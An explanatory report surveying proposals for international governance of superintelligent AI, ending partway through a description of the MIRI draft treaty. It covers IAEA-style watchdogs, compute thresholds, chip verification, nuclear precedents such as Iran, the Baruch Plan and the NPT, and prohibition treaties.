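# Responses to Proposals for International Governance of Superintelligent AI

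## The proposals that people have been responding to

Proposals for the international governance of superintelligent AI would put the most capable AI systems under an arrangement shared by several states. Some would set up an agency with inspectors. Others would ban such systems by treaty, build them in a single joint project, or limit how fast companies advance. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all fields. It does not yet exist, and OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) still describes it as a future development.

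The current round of proposals began in 2023. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review them in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and trace the burst of policy-making to the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Governments held summits in Britain, South Korea and France, several countries founded institutes to test AI models, and the European Union added rules for general-purpose AI to its AI Act. Many researchers thought this was too little, because so much of it relied on voluntary commitments or vague principles. They wanted agreements between states because domestic law cannot solve some of the problems. The supply chain for AI hardware crosses borders, and so would the harm from an accident. A state that regulates alone may also neglect safety for fear of losing ground to one that does not regulate.

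In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree by 2027 on a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* in The Brussels Times.

### What people mean by superintelligence

Some of the disagreement over governance comes from differing definitions of superintelligence. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders described it as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is usually taken to be AI that performs at human level across all cognitive work. The news site The Decoder pointed out at the time that they did not define superintelligence further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American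 research organisation, define it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. None of these definitions gives inspectors a threshold they can measure, which is why so many proposals count computer operations instead.

An American document on "Super Intelligence" written after 29 September 2026 may be about ordinary AI rather than machines that outthink people. On that date President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. According to the text in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That includes a program that recommends films. MeriTalk's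 *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* noted that the White House used the term that same week for a web portal where people ask about government services.

### OpenAI's post of May 2023

Three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made three of the main kinds of proposal in *Governance of superintelligence*, a short text the company published on 22 May 2023. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Because they thought the risk could be existential, they argued that governments and companies could not wait for harm before acting. They cited nuclear energy and synthetic biology as precedents.

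They first proposed that the leading AI projects coordinate, and suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could set up one project that many existing efforts would join. Or the developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, with a new international organisation backing the agreement. They gave no figure for the yearly limit and no unit for measuring it. The missing unit is the more serious gap, because nobody can enforce the limit without a way to measure capability.

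OpenAI also wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, an idea it had already put to a US Senate hearing. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Under its system of safeguards, states declare their nuclear material and keep accounts of it, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. OpenAI's counterpart would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or resources. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and set limits on deployment and levels of security. OpenAI wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. It did not say what would happen to a state that refused to admit inspectors.

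Testing is a weak point in this design. A nuclear inspector can weigh and count material, whereas an AI inspector has to judge what a program might do. Scholefield and colleagues describe the evaluation of AI models as an immature science in which rewording a prompt can shift the result considerably. They cite the British government's AI Security Institute, which has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite a researcher named Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. If this is right, many audit results would be largely inconclusive.

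The agency was to come last. Companies could first voluntarily adopt parts of what it might one day require, and individual countries could then implement the same requirements. Altman and his co-authors set no dates for these steps and named no event that would force the move from one to the next. In the meantime, a company that restrains itself is at a disadvantage to rivals that do not. OpenAI itself complained in November 2026 that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

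"Governance of superintelligence", OpenAI's 2023 proposal, would have let companies and open-source projects develop systems below a capability threshold without licences or audits. It judged the risks of the systems of 2023 to be about as large as those of other internet technologies, and warned that applying the same standards to weaker systems would weaken regulators' focus on the dangerous ones. There is a sensible case for this exemption, though by the proposal's own account of the risks, it would also have covered what OpenAI was then selling.

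They added two points that have received little attention in later debate. They said that making a superintelligence safe was an unsolved research problem, so an agency could demand safety without anyone knowing how to provide it. They also argued that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds within which AI systems operate, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

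### Compute and where to draw the line

An inspectorate needs a rule for deciding whom to inspect. The proposed rule is usually based on compute, the computing power that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers measure compute in single arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and write the totals as powers of ten because they are so large. A total of 10²⁵ FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros, ten times as much as 10²⁴. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

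There are two main arguments for such thresholds. The first is that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and greater capability can bring greater risk. The second is that compute comes from physical chips made by a small number of firms, so authorities can detect it, count it and deny access to it. Scholefield and colleagues present the threshold as a first filter for identifying models that deserve closer examination, since exceeding it does not show that a model is dangerous.

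The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models "with systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report on models above 10²⁶. Most proposals for international agreements set lower thresholds. Four in the survey by Scholefield and colleagues span a factor of ten thousand: Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10²¹, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and his co-authors 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵.

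Scher and colleagues give an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. A model of that size would fall below the European threshold and PauseAI's compute threshold, but above Trager's. The MIRI draft, which forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP, would prohibit training another model that large.

Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Scaling laws are patterns in past results that may not continue, and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the same threshold allows stronger models each year. Miotti and Wasil propose that states meet at least annually in Geneva to revise it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, think a revision every couple of months might be necessary, which would be difficult for a treaty body. Researchers also disagree on whether to count only the compute used in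 the main training run or to include the compute used to improve the model afterwards and to run it.

The alternatives to compute also have problems. The number of parameters (the internal values that a model learns) tracks compute closely but is harder to monitor. There is no standard measure of training data quality. Regulators' actual concern is capability, and PauseAI includes it in its threshold, but concedes that capability is hard to predict before training and that the rule might be hard to enforce.

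### How anyone would check

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Scher and colleagues describe in detail how it might work for AI, starting with the chips. Governments would first have to find existing chips, using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would then track new chips from the factory, which is easier because production is so concentrated. The harder job after that would be monitoring what the chips do, especially whether they are running an existing model or training a new one.

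At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the machines. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do part of the inspectors' work and allow more uses with fewer visits. The draft prohibits anyone from holding more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues consider these measures practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide.

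SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) is gloomier because inspectors can physically examine aircraft and enrichment plants, but companies train frontier models inside data centres where outsiders can see little. The two accounts are compatible, since SiliconANGLE describes the situation in July 2026 and the MIRI team describes a regime that states would have to build. Counting chips does not control knowledge, and better algorithms can substitute for chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some kinds of AI research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

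### The claim about a surveillance regime

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever ended their post with two reasons for building superintelligence. They expected it to make the world much better, and they thought that stopping it would be riskier and harder than people suppose. They argued that the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, more and more groups are trying, and it lies on the path the field is already following. Stopping it, they wrote, would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

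This argument is in tension with the rest of the post. An agency that oversees every project above a threshold must first find them all, including hidden ones, and inspectors enforcing a ban would face much the same search. Falling costs make both jobs harder. The post presents tracking compute and energy use as grounds for hope that its agency could work, and a ban could rely on the same tracking.

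A better version of the claim, which they did not spell out, is that oversight gives developers less reason to hide than a ban does. Developers who comply with oversight can carry on and collect the benefits, whereas a ban denies all of those benefits to everyone for as long as it lasts. A ban would therefore probably need more monitoring, and would have to sustain it for longer.

Scher and colleagues disagree about feasibility. They believe their limits would have been technically sufficient had states adopted them in 2025, but acknowledge that political will was lacking and that the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. How well the word "surveillance" fits depends on what inspectors monitor. Counting chips in data centres resembles nuclear accounting, while interviewing researchers about their work is much closer to surveillance.

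### Five families of proposal

Most later proposals develop one piece of the 2023 post or reject its last argument. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note from the research organisation Forethought, takes up the joint project and models it on Intelsat, the satellite body that states created in the 1960s. The yearly limit in the 2023 post would have capped the rate at which AI improves. OpenAI's November 2026 essay instead proposes capping how far superintelligence may outstrip people, and Altman said that this limit could rise as safety measures earned confidence and as human abilities grew. OpenAI now suggests that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is the most promising basis for thresholds when developers use it alongside other tests, which partly supplies the missing unit of measurement.

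The newest proposals are for a forum led by the United States. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters in May 2026 that the company would support such a body with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). AI company executives discussed a standards forum with heads of government at the G7 summit the next month, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Altman set out a version in the *Financial Times* on 1 July.

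| Family | Example | Who proposed it, and when | What it would control | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog agency | An agency on the model of the IAEA | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI, May 2023 | Projects above a capability or compute threshold, through inspections, audits, safety tests and limits on deployment | A new international authority |
| Prohibition treaty | A draft agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence | Scher and colleagues at MIRI, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP (forbidden) and from 10²² to 10²⁴ (only with approval and monitoring); AI chips; some research | A coalition under the United States and China, using sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of forbidden projects |
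| Joint international project | "Intelsat for AGI" | Forethought, January 2026 | All frontier training by members, who could do it only inside the project | Member states, which would cut countries that keep training frontier models out of AI-related trade |
| Agreed pacing | Limits on superintelligence relative to people | Altman and Brockman of OpenAI, November 2026 | How far AI may exceed human ability, and progress past successive thresholds | Developers, under shared industry standards |
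| US-led forum with China as a member | A body that would link national AI safety institutes | Lehane of OpenAI, May 2026, as reported by Claims Journal | Safety standards for advanced AI | Unsettled; Altman's July version would offer the technology to those who follow the rules |

The proposals differ most in the last column. The MIRI draft is backed by coercion, Forethought relies on trade, and the two most recent OpenAI ideas depend largely on developers and states wanting to take part. China's role also varies. China would govern the MIRI agreement jointly with the United States, but it could only join Forethought's project, not found it, because the note assumes that Washington would refuse to have it as a founder.

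Some proposals also belong to more than one family. According to the review by Scholefield and colleagues, Bilge's treaty reserves training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and forbids it above 2.5 × 10²⁵, so it is both a joint project and a prohibition. Someone who supports or opposes "international oversight" may have any of these proposals in mind.

The evidence on how people have responded comes in several kinds, each with its own weakness. Published arguments give reasons but don't show how many people share them, and some of the writers have money at stake. Surveys measure how many people hold a view, but the answers depend on the question. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reports that 71% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll preferred stricter guardrails on AI, but that figure doesn't show whether they would want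 a watchdog or a ban. Signatories are self-selected, including the tens of thousands who backed a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. What companies do is harder to fake than what they write, but outsiders often know of it only from the company, which can also change course. Official records establish what a government signed or said on a given day, but not whether it meant it or will keep to it.

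## Arguments over a nuclear-style watchdog for AI

Most people who call for an "IAEA for AI" have the agency's safeguards in mind, so the argument is largely about how well those safeguards work and which parts of them would also work for AI.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all the nuclear material they use for peaceful purposes. According to the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2021), each state begins by declaring to the IAEA its initial inventory of material and the designs of its facilities. It then reports imports, exports and changes in stock. It needs a national accounting system to do this.

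Inspectors then check the declaration. In its 2024 brochure on safeguards, the IAEA likens the work to a bank audit. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what the state reported, then count, weigh and measure the material to confirm it is there. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Inspectors also take dust samples, because traces can show that a plant has handled undeclared plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

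The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Inspectors aim to detect the diversion of that much within a month, or within three months if the material has been in a reactor. For low-enriched uranium, which is much further from being usable in a weapon, the target is a year.

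If the figures don't match, the agency asks the state to explain. If the explanation fails, according to Carlson's *IAEA safeguards* (2022), inspectors report non-compliance to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board must tell the state to remedy the non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Board doesn't have to prove that the state built a weapon, and it may also report a state when inspectors cannot verify that all the material has stayed in peaceful use. By 2022 the agency had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Carlson finds it surprising that "diversion" and "non-compliance" still have no accepted definitions.

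Proposals for AI copy these steps to differing degrees. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes that inspectors visit the largest data centres and audit the systems that companies train or run there. They would also check that no chips had gone missing and that nobody was carrying model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) out on thumb drives. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, based on the itemised list of material that a nuclear facility submits. Other steps appear in OpenAI's 2023 post and the draft treaty by researchers at MIRI.

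| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Proposed equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | The state reports its nuclear material, its facilities and changes in stock | Companies or states report AI chips, the data centres that hold them, and large training runs |
| Account | Inspectors compare records with reports and with the material itself | Inspectors count chips and check what companies are using them for |
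| Watch between visits | Seals, cameras and radiation detectors | Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, once they exist |
| Look for what nobody declared | Dust samples, satellite images, short-notice access | Supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections |
| Judge the use | Has the material stayed in peaceful use? | Does the model pass tests of safety and security? |
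| Act on a discrepancy | Board of Governors, then the Security Council | No answer in OpenAI's post; sanctions or disruption by a coalition of states in the MIRI draft |

Model tests have no real nuclear counterpart. Eight kilograms of plutonium is equally dangerous in any country, but AI has no agreed "significant quantity".

A larger mismatch is in which countries must admit inspectors. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) choose which civilian facilities to offer for safeguards, and the IAEA inspects some of those. An AI watchdog would most need to see what companies are doing in the United States and China, so it would have to ask more of those two governments than the IAEA does.

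Safeguards have also worked better on declared material than on hidden programmes. Iraq's secret weapons effort, run partly inside its declared nuclear programme, came to light only in 1991. The IAEA acknowledges that it was not well equipped to find such efforts. It responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. By mid-2024 it was in force in 142 of the 190 states with safeguards agreements. Where it isn't in force, the agency's yearly conclusion normally covers only declared material. An AI inspectorate that relied on declared data centres would have the same difficulty finding hidden ones.

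### What scholars take from the nuclear case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Hatz searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, combining "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA", and also followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, make no recommendations, or are about extending existing law to particular uses of AI such as autonomous weapons.

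Hatz sorts the works into four areas, which are the early development of transformative technologies, security strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Writers on domestic regulation are fairly optimistic that governments can adapt what nuclear and aviation regulators already do, but most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the model. Several writers would combine functions from different existing bodies instead of copying one.

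Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides concepts that can be adapted to AI. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, for example, draw on nuclear deterrence for their theory that states hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because rivals could sabotage the attempt. The comparison also provides warnings about what failed, and it makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss because governments once took equally ambitious ones seriously.

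This endorsement is weaker than it may sound, because Hatz counts even the discovery that a nuclear policy would fail for AI as a useful lesson. By that standard almost any careful comparison is useful, so the endorsement gives no particular support to building an agency.

Her selection rules also limit what the review can show. Someone who thinks the comparison is worthless is unlikely to write a paper drawing lessons from it, so the 43 works can't be used to estimate what share of scholars accept it. Her English-language search misses what Chinese and Russian specialists publish in their own languages, which matters because a watchdog without China would leave out one of the main countries it was meant to inspect. The review maps arguments but doesn't test whether AI policies modelled on nuclear ones would work.

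### Software, chips and copied models

In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, a comment for the British policy institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that AI, being essentially software, would be difficult or even impossible to contain, especially as open-source models spread. Building a nuclear weapon, by contrast, requires special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them.

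Supporters of a watchdog reply that AI depends on hardware. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Girish Sastry and his co-authors, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that this lets governments control AI through chips in a way they cannot through data or algorithms. Hatz also reports a study of nuclear arms control by Mauricio Baker. He thinks the difficulties of verifying AI could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided that inspectors concentrate on things they can check, such as chips, and governments develop the methods in advance.

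Brundage goes further and thinks chips would be easier to inspect than nuclear material. He contrasts TSMC and ASML, each the only company of its kind, with the world's nine nuclear powers. The comparison isn't quite like-for-like, because it compares suppliers in the chip industry with owners of nuclear weapons.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think chips are a poor analogue for uranium. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls. They also regard the dominance of a few suppliers as temporary, since controls give Chinese firms a reason to develop their own chips, and better algorithms can partly make up for weaker hardware. Sastry and his co-authors concede part of this argument. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because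 they are not radioactive. Releasing a trained model also has no nuclear equivalent because, unlike a state that gives away enriched uranium, a company that releases a model keeps the original while anyone can download a copy.

Chips can therefore serve the same purpose as fissile material only during training. Inspectors could probably learn who is training the very largest models, but counting chips would do nothing to control a model that people had already copied. Even for training, Brundage expects it to be feasible to track the ten largest data centres but much harder to track the top hundred, let alone the top thousand. A watchdog that tracks chips makes most sense if dangerous capabilities stay confined to the biggest projects for some time, and Horowitz and Kahn doubt that the most consequential uses will stay confined to those projects.

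### Many uses, and private owners

Horowitz and Kahn object more broadly that AI is a general-purpose technology with applications in nearly every sector and is not itself a weapon. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Owning even one old nuclear weapon transforms a state's strategic position, whereas a slightly worse AI system is for most purposes just slightly less useful. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

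Afina and Lewis also like the FDA model, under which developers would release AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments. For the international level, they prefer a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or a body like the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its rules. None of these would give inspectors the power to stop a training run. Their choice is reasonable given that they saw no hard evidence of catastrophic risk, but their alternatives address different dangers from the ones OpenAI had in mind.

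In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes the idea that nuclear technology came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous use. She writes that most proliferation crises were about where that line lay, and that drawing it took political, legal and technical negotiation. Power stations and bombs both use enriched uranium, for example, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set the limit at 3.67% enrichment, compared with the 90% needed for a weapon, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

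AI's generality is a strong argument against an inspectorate for all AI, but a weaker one against an agency that inspects only the most powerful systems. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage, making it more like nuclear weapons, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Inspectors would still have to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same chips. In a study that Hatz reviews, Hickey draws on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a missile agreement between Washington and Moscow, to recommend making permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart before anyone tries to verify a limit.

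Several of the works in Hatz's review add that private companies lead AI development, while states controlled nuclear technology in its early years. This looks like less of an obstacle, because nuclear safeguards already rely on governments, which collect figures on the nuclear material in their territory and are accountable to the IAEA for them. A government could require similar figures from the companies that run data centres. Commercial secrecy is likely to cause more trouble. Krawec thinks developers might cooperate more readily if their hardware lists went only to the inspecting body, just as state declarations to the IAEA stay confidential. Even then, a government might hesitate to let foreigners inspect a company it regards as a national asset.

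### No Hiroshima, and less time

Stewart argued in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, June 2023) that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and know what it consists of. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everybody what nuclear weapons do, but Stewart thought that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis made much the same point later that month. Both pieces describe the evidence at the time, but their political claim that states first need a shared view of the danger doesn't depend on the date.

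Röhrlich finds the usual story about Hiroshima too simple. It took more than a decade after the war to set up the first international nuclear authority, and several leading figures believed they couldn't stop nuclear weapons from spreading. When President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, he wanted to share civilian technology and limit the spread of weapons. According to Röhrlich, he was also trying to make nuclear development respectable despite its risks, and to shape the new world order. States adopted the instruments they were willing to accept, although more foolproof ones were available.

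Her account weakens the objection but does not remove it. A shared shock was not enough to produce an inspectorate in the 1940s, but nuclear history cannot show whether states could have created one without a shock, because the shock came first.

The slow pace of the 1950s supports another criticism, that AI would develop too fast for any institution to govern it. The IAEA's Board took until 1997 to approve the Additional Protocol, six years after the discovery in Iraq that exposed the need for it. Inspectors also need time to react. Brundage notes that the 2015 agreement aimed to keep Iran's "breakout time", the period between deciding to build a bomb and having one, at about a year, which was long enough for diplomats to negotiate. He thinks the equivalent for some critical changes in AI could conceivably be hours, minutes or even seconds, though he adds that the most dangerous activities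 may take months and that nobody knows yet.

Brundage hopes that AI systems could help close the gap by working as auditors, but he says he doesn't know how much they would help. Other states would have to trust the auditing system, and they would probably want to know who trained it.

### Inspection without enforcement

Akash Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, examines what happens after inspectors find a violation. He values inspection and wants international agreements on AI, but stresses that the IAEA cannot punish anyone. In the early 2000s, after whistleblowers revealed a secret Iranian nuclear programme, inspectors confirmed violations and the agency reported Iran to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, then negotiations, then a 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United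 States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions.

His two other cases involve the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a separate body with a similar design. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges for breaking the ban on chemical weapons, but stronger measures stalled in the Security Council, where Syria's ally Russia has a veto. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but the OPCW had opened no official investigation by the time Wasil wrote. Only the Iranian case tests the IAEA itself, but the chemical weapons cases show the same dependence on the great powers.

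Wasil wrote that the Iranian agreement had not fully dissolved, but the case has since become much worse for the agency. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Brundage, writing during the bombing, observed that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions. Governments did disagree about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder for inspectors to establish than the scale of its enrichment. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem. The equivalent in an AI company might be establishing whether managers have quietly switched off a safety feature that was slowing research.

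The next step in the procedure took another fifteen months. In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such report on Iran in twenty years (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Murphy considered concrete action unlikely because Russia and China, which both voted against the report, have vetoes on the Council. At a Council session in October, the two countries opposed even the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

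The British ambassador Corinne Kitsell (2025), in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, told the Board that the Council had recently reimposed six earlier resolutions. But Arab News reports that by November 2026 inspectors had still seen only the Bushehr power station, and that the agency could not conclude that Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful use. Before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check how much is left.

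The United States and China have Security Council vetoes, so an AI watchdog that reported violations to the Council could do little about the two governments whose companies it would most need to restrain. Military force, which is also the last resort in the MIRI draft, can leave inspectors knowing less. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June 2025 because of the attacks, and has largely had to guess about the country's uranium since then.

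Inspection can still be useful. Afina and Lewis, who reject the nuclear model for AI, call the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. In 2023 they credited the agency with helping to reverse every violation it had found except North Korea's. They counted Iran as a success "thus far", but few people would now. Brundage thinks the 2025 crisis might not have happened if the 2015 agreement had survived. If he is right, the weak point was the political agreement behind the inspections, and an AI agency would need a more durable one.

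### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The two historical cases that come up most often both concern what kind of bargain states will accept. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have had states surrender nuclear technology to an international organisation that controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, in a study that Hatz summarises, attribute the plan's failure to the beginning of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Benjamin Boudreaux and his co-authors emphasise that the Soviet leadership saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance.

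The NPT took longer to negotiate and required less. Ireland first proposed a ban on spreading nuclear weapons in 1958, but serious negotiations began only in 1965. By then President Kennedy had warned that there might be 15 to 20 nuclear powers by 1975, according to the US Department of Energy. The treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons for the time being, but committed them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other country that joined agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. Boudreaux and his co-authors think the superpowers agreed to this once each was vulnerable to the other and both stood to gain from preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

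They conclude that a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like and see restraint as in their own interest. They also warn that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. Forethought's joint project, which China could join but not as a founder, is open to this complaint.

An agreement closer to the NPT would have a different drawback. A group of advanced states would keep the strongest systems and everyone else would depend on them, which is also a long-standing grievance about the nuclear order. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, try to soften this with a proposal they call "NPT+". Only some states would have advanced AI, but they would accept rules on its use and share the benefits.

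The Baruch Plan and the NPT differed in ambition, timing and what they let the great powers keep, so comparing them cannot show which difference decided the outcome. Mutual vulnerability may have made the NPT possible, or the treaty may have succeeded simply because it did not require the strongest states to disarm first. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves caution against generalising from a single case and mention possible biases in the historical record. Toby Ord, another author in the review, points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals.

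The treaty's later record has the same problem. Fewer than ten countries have nuclear weapons, well short of Kennedy's forecast, and the Department of Energy counts at least 15 others that seriously considered developing them and decided against it. No one knows how many of those would have gone ahead without the treaty. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

### Borrowing the tools without the agency

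Krawec looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses in state evaluation, its roughly yearly judgement of whether a state is keeping its obligations. She avoids the dispute over whether to build an "IAEA for AI". For each counterpart, she assesses how technically complex it would be, whether it would need cooperation between states, who would be willing to adopt it and how soon it could start. She most wants to carry over the IAEA's cross-checking. Its analysts compare what a state reports with what inspectors find and what other sources show, so a false declaration has to be consistent with several sources to go undetected.

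Krawec considers a database of public information the most feasible of the three tools she discusses at length. The IAEA's version searches the web for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity. It refreshes twice a day and tags each item by country and facility, and analysts confirm or discard the results. An AI version could track model releases, patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build one without permission from any government or company, although Krawec accepts that its coverage would be incomplete.

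Krawec gives a middling rating to voluntary reporting. Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about trade in uranium ore concentrates. AI developers already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's capabilities and risks, and Krawec suggests adding known cases of misuse, participation in outside audits and the specific results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She expects companies to agree partly because they hope to avoid stricter laws. This is plausible, but it means companies could become less willing if the threat of legislation fades.

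The hardware list ranks last. These ratings are Krawec's own judgements, not the results of a trial, but the order is a problem for anyone who hopes to get the benefits of safeguards without an inspectorate. The database can only collect what is already public, and voluntary reports contain what companies choose to disclose. A complete list of chips that inspectors could compare with the machines in the building is much closer to what the IAEA does with uranium. Krawec rates it low because it would need a central body with the power to make companies hand over the list.

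## Arguments over a treaty to halt superintelligence, and over its alternatives

In November 2025, Scher and other MIRI researchers published a draft agreement that is the most detailed plan so far for stopping superintelligence by agreement between states. One of its milder requirements is the compulsory list of AI chips that Krawec thinks would be very hard to obtain.

### What the MIRI draft would require

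The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, so each could veto any decision. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. Its head could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues consider both countries indispensable. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

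The draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require permits above 10²², and limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. States could no longer stop people from using those models, but they might still prevent large modifications. A developer seeking a permit for a new model would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing.

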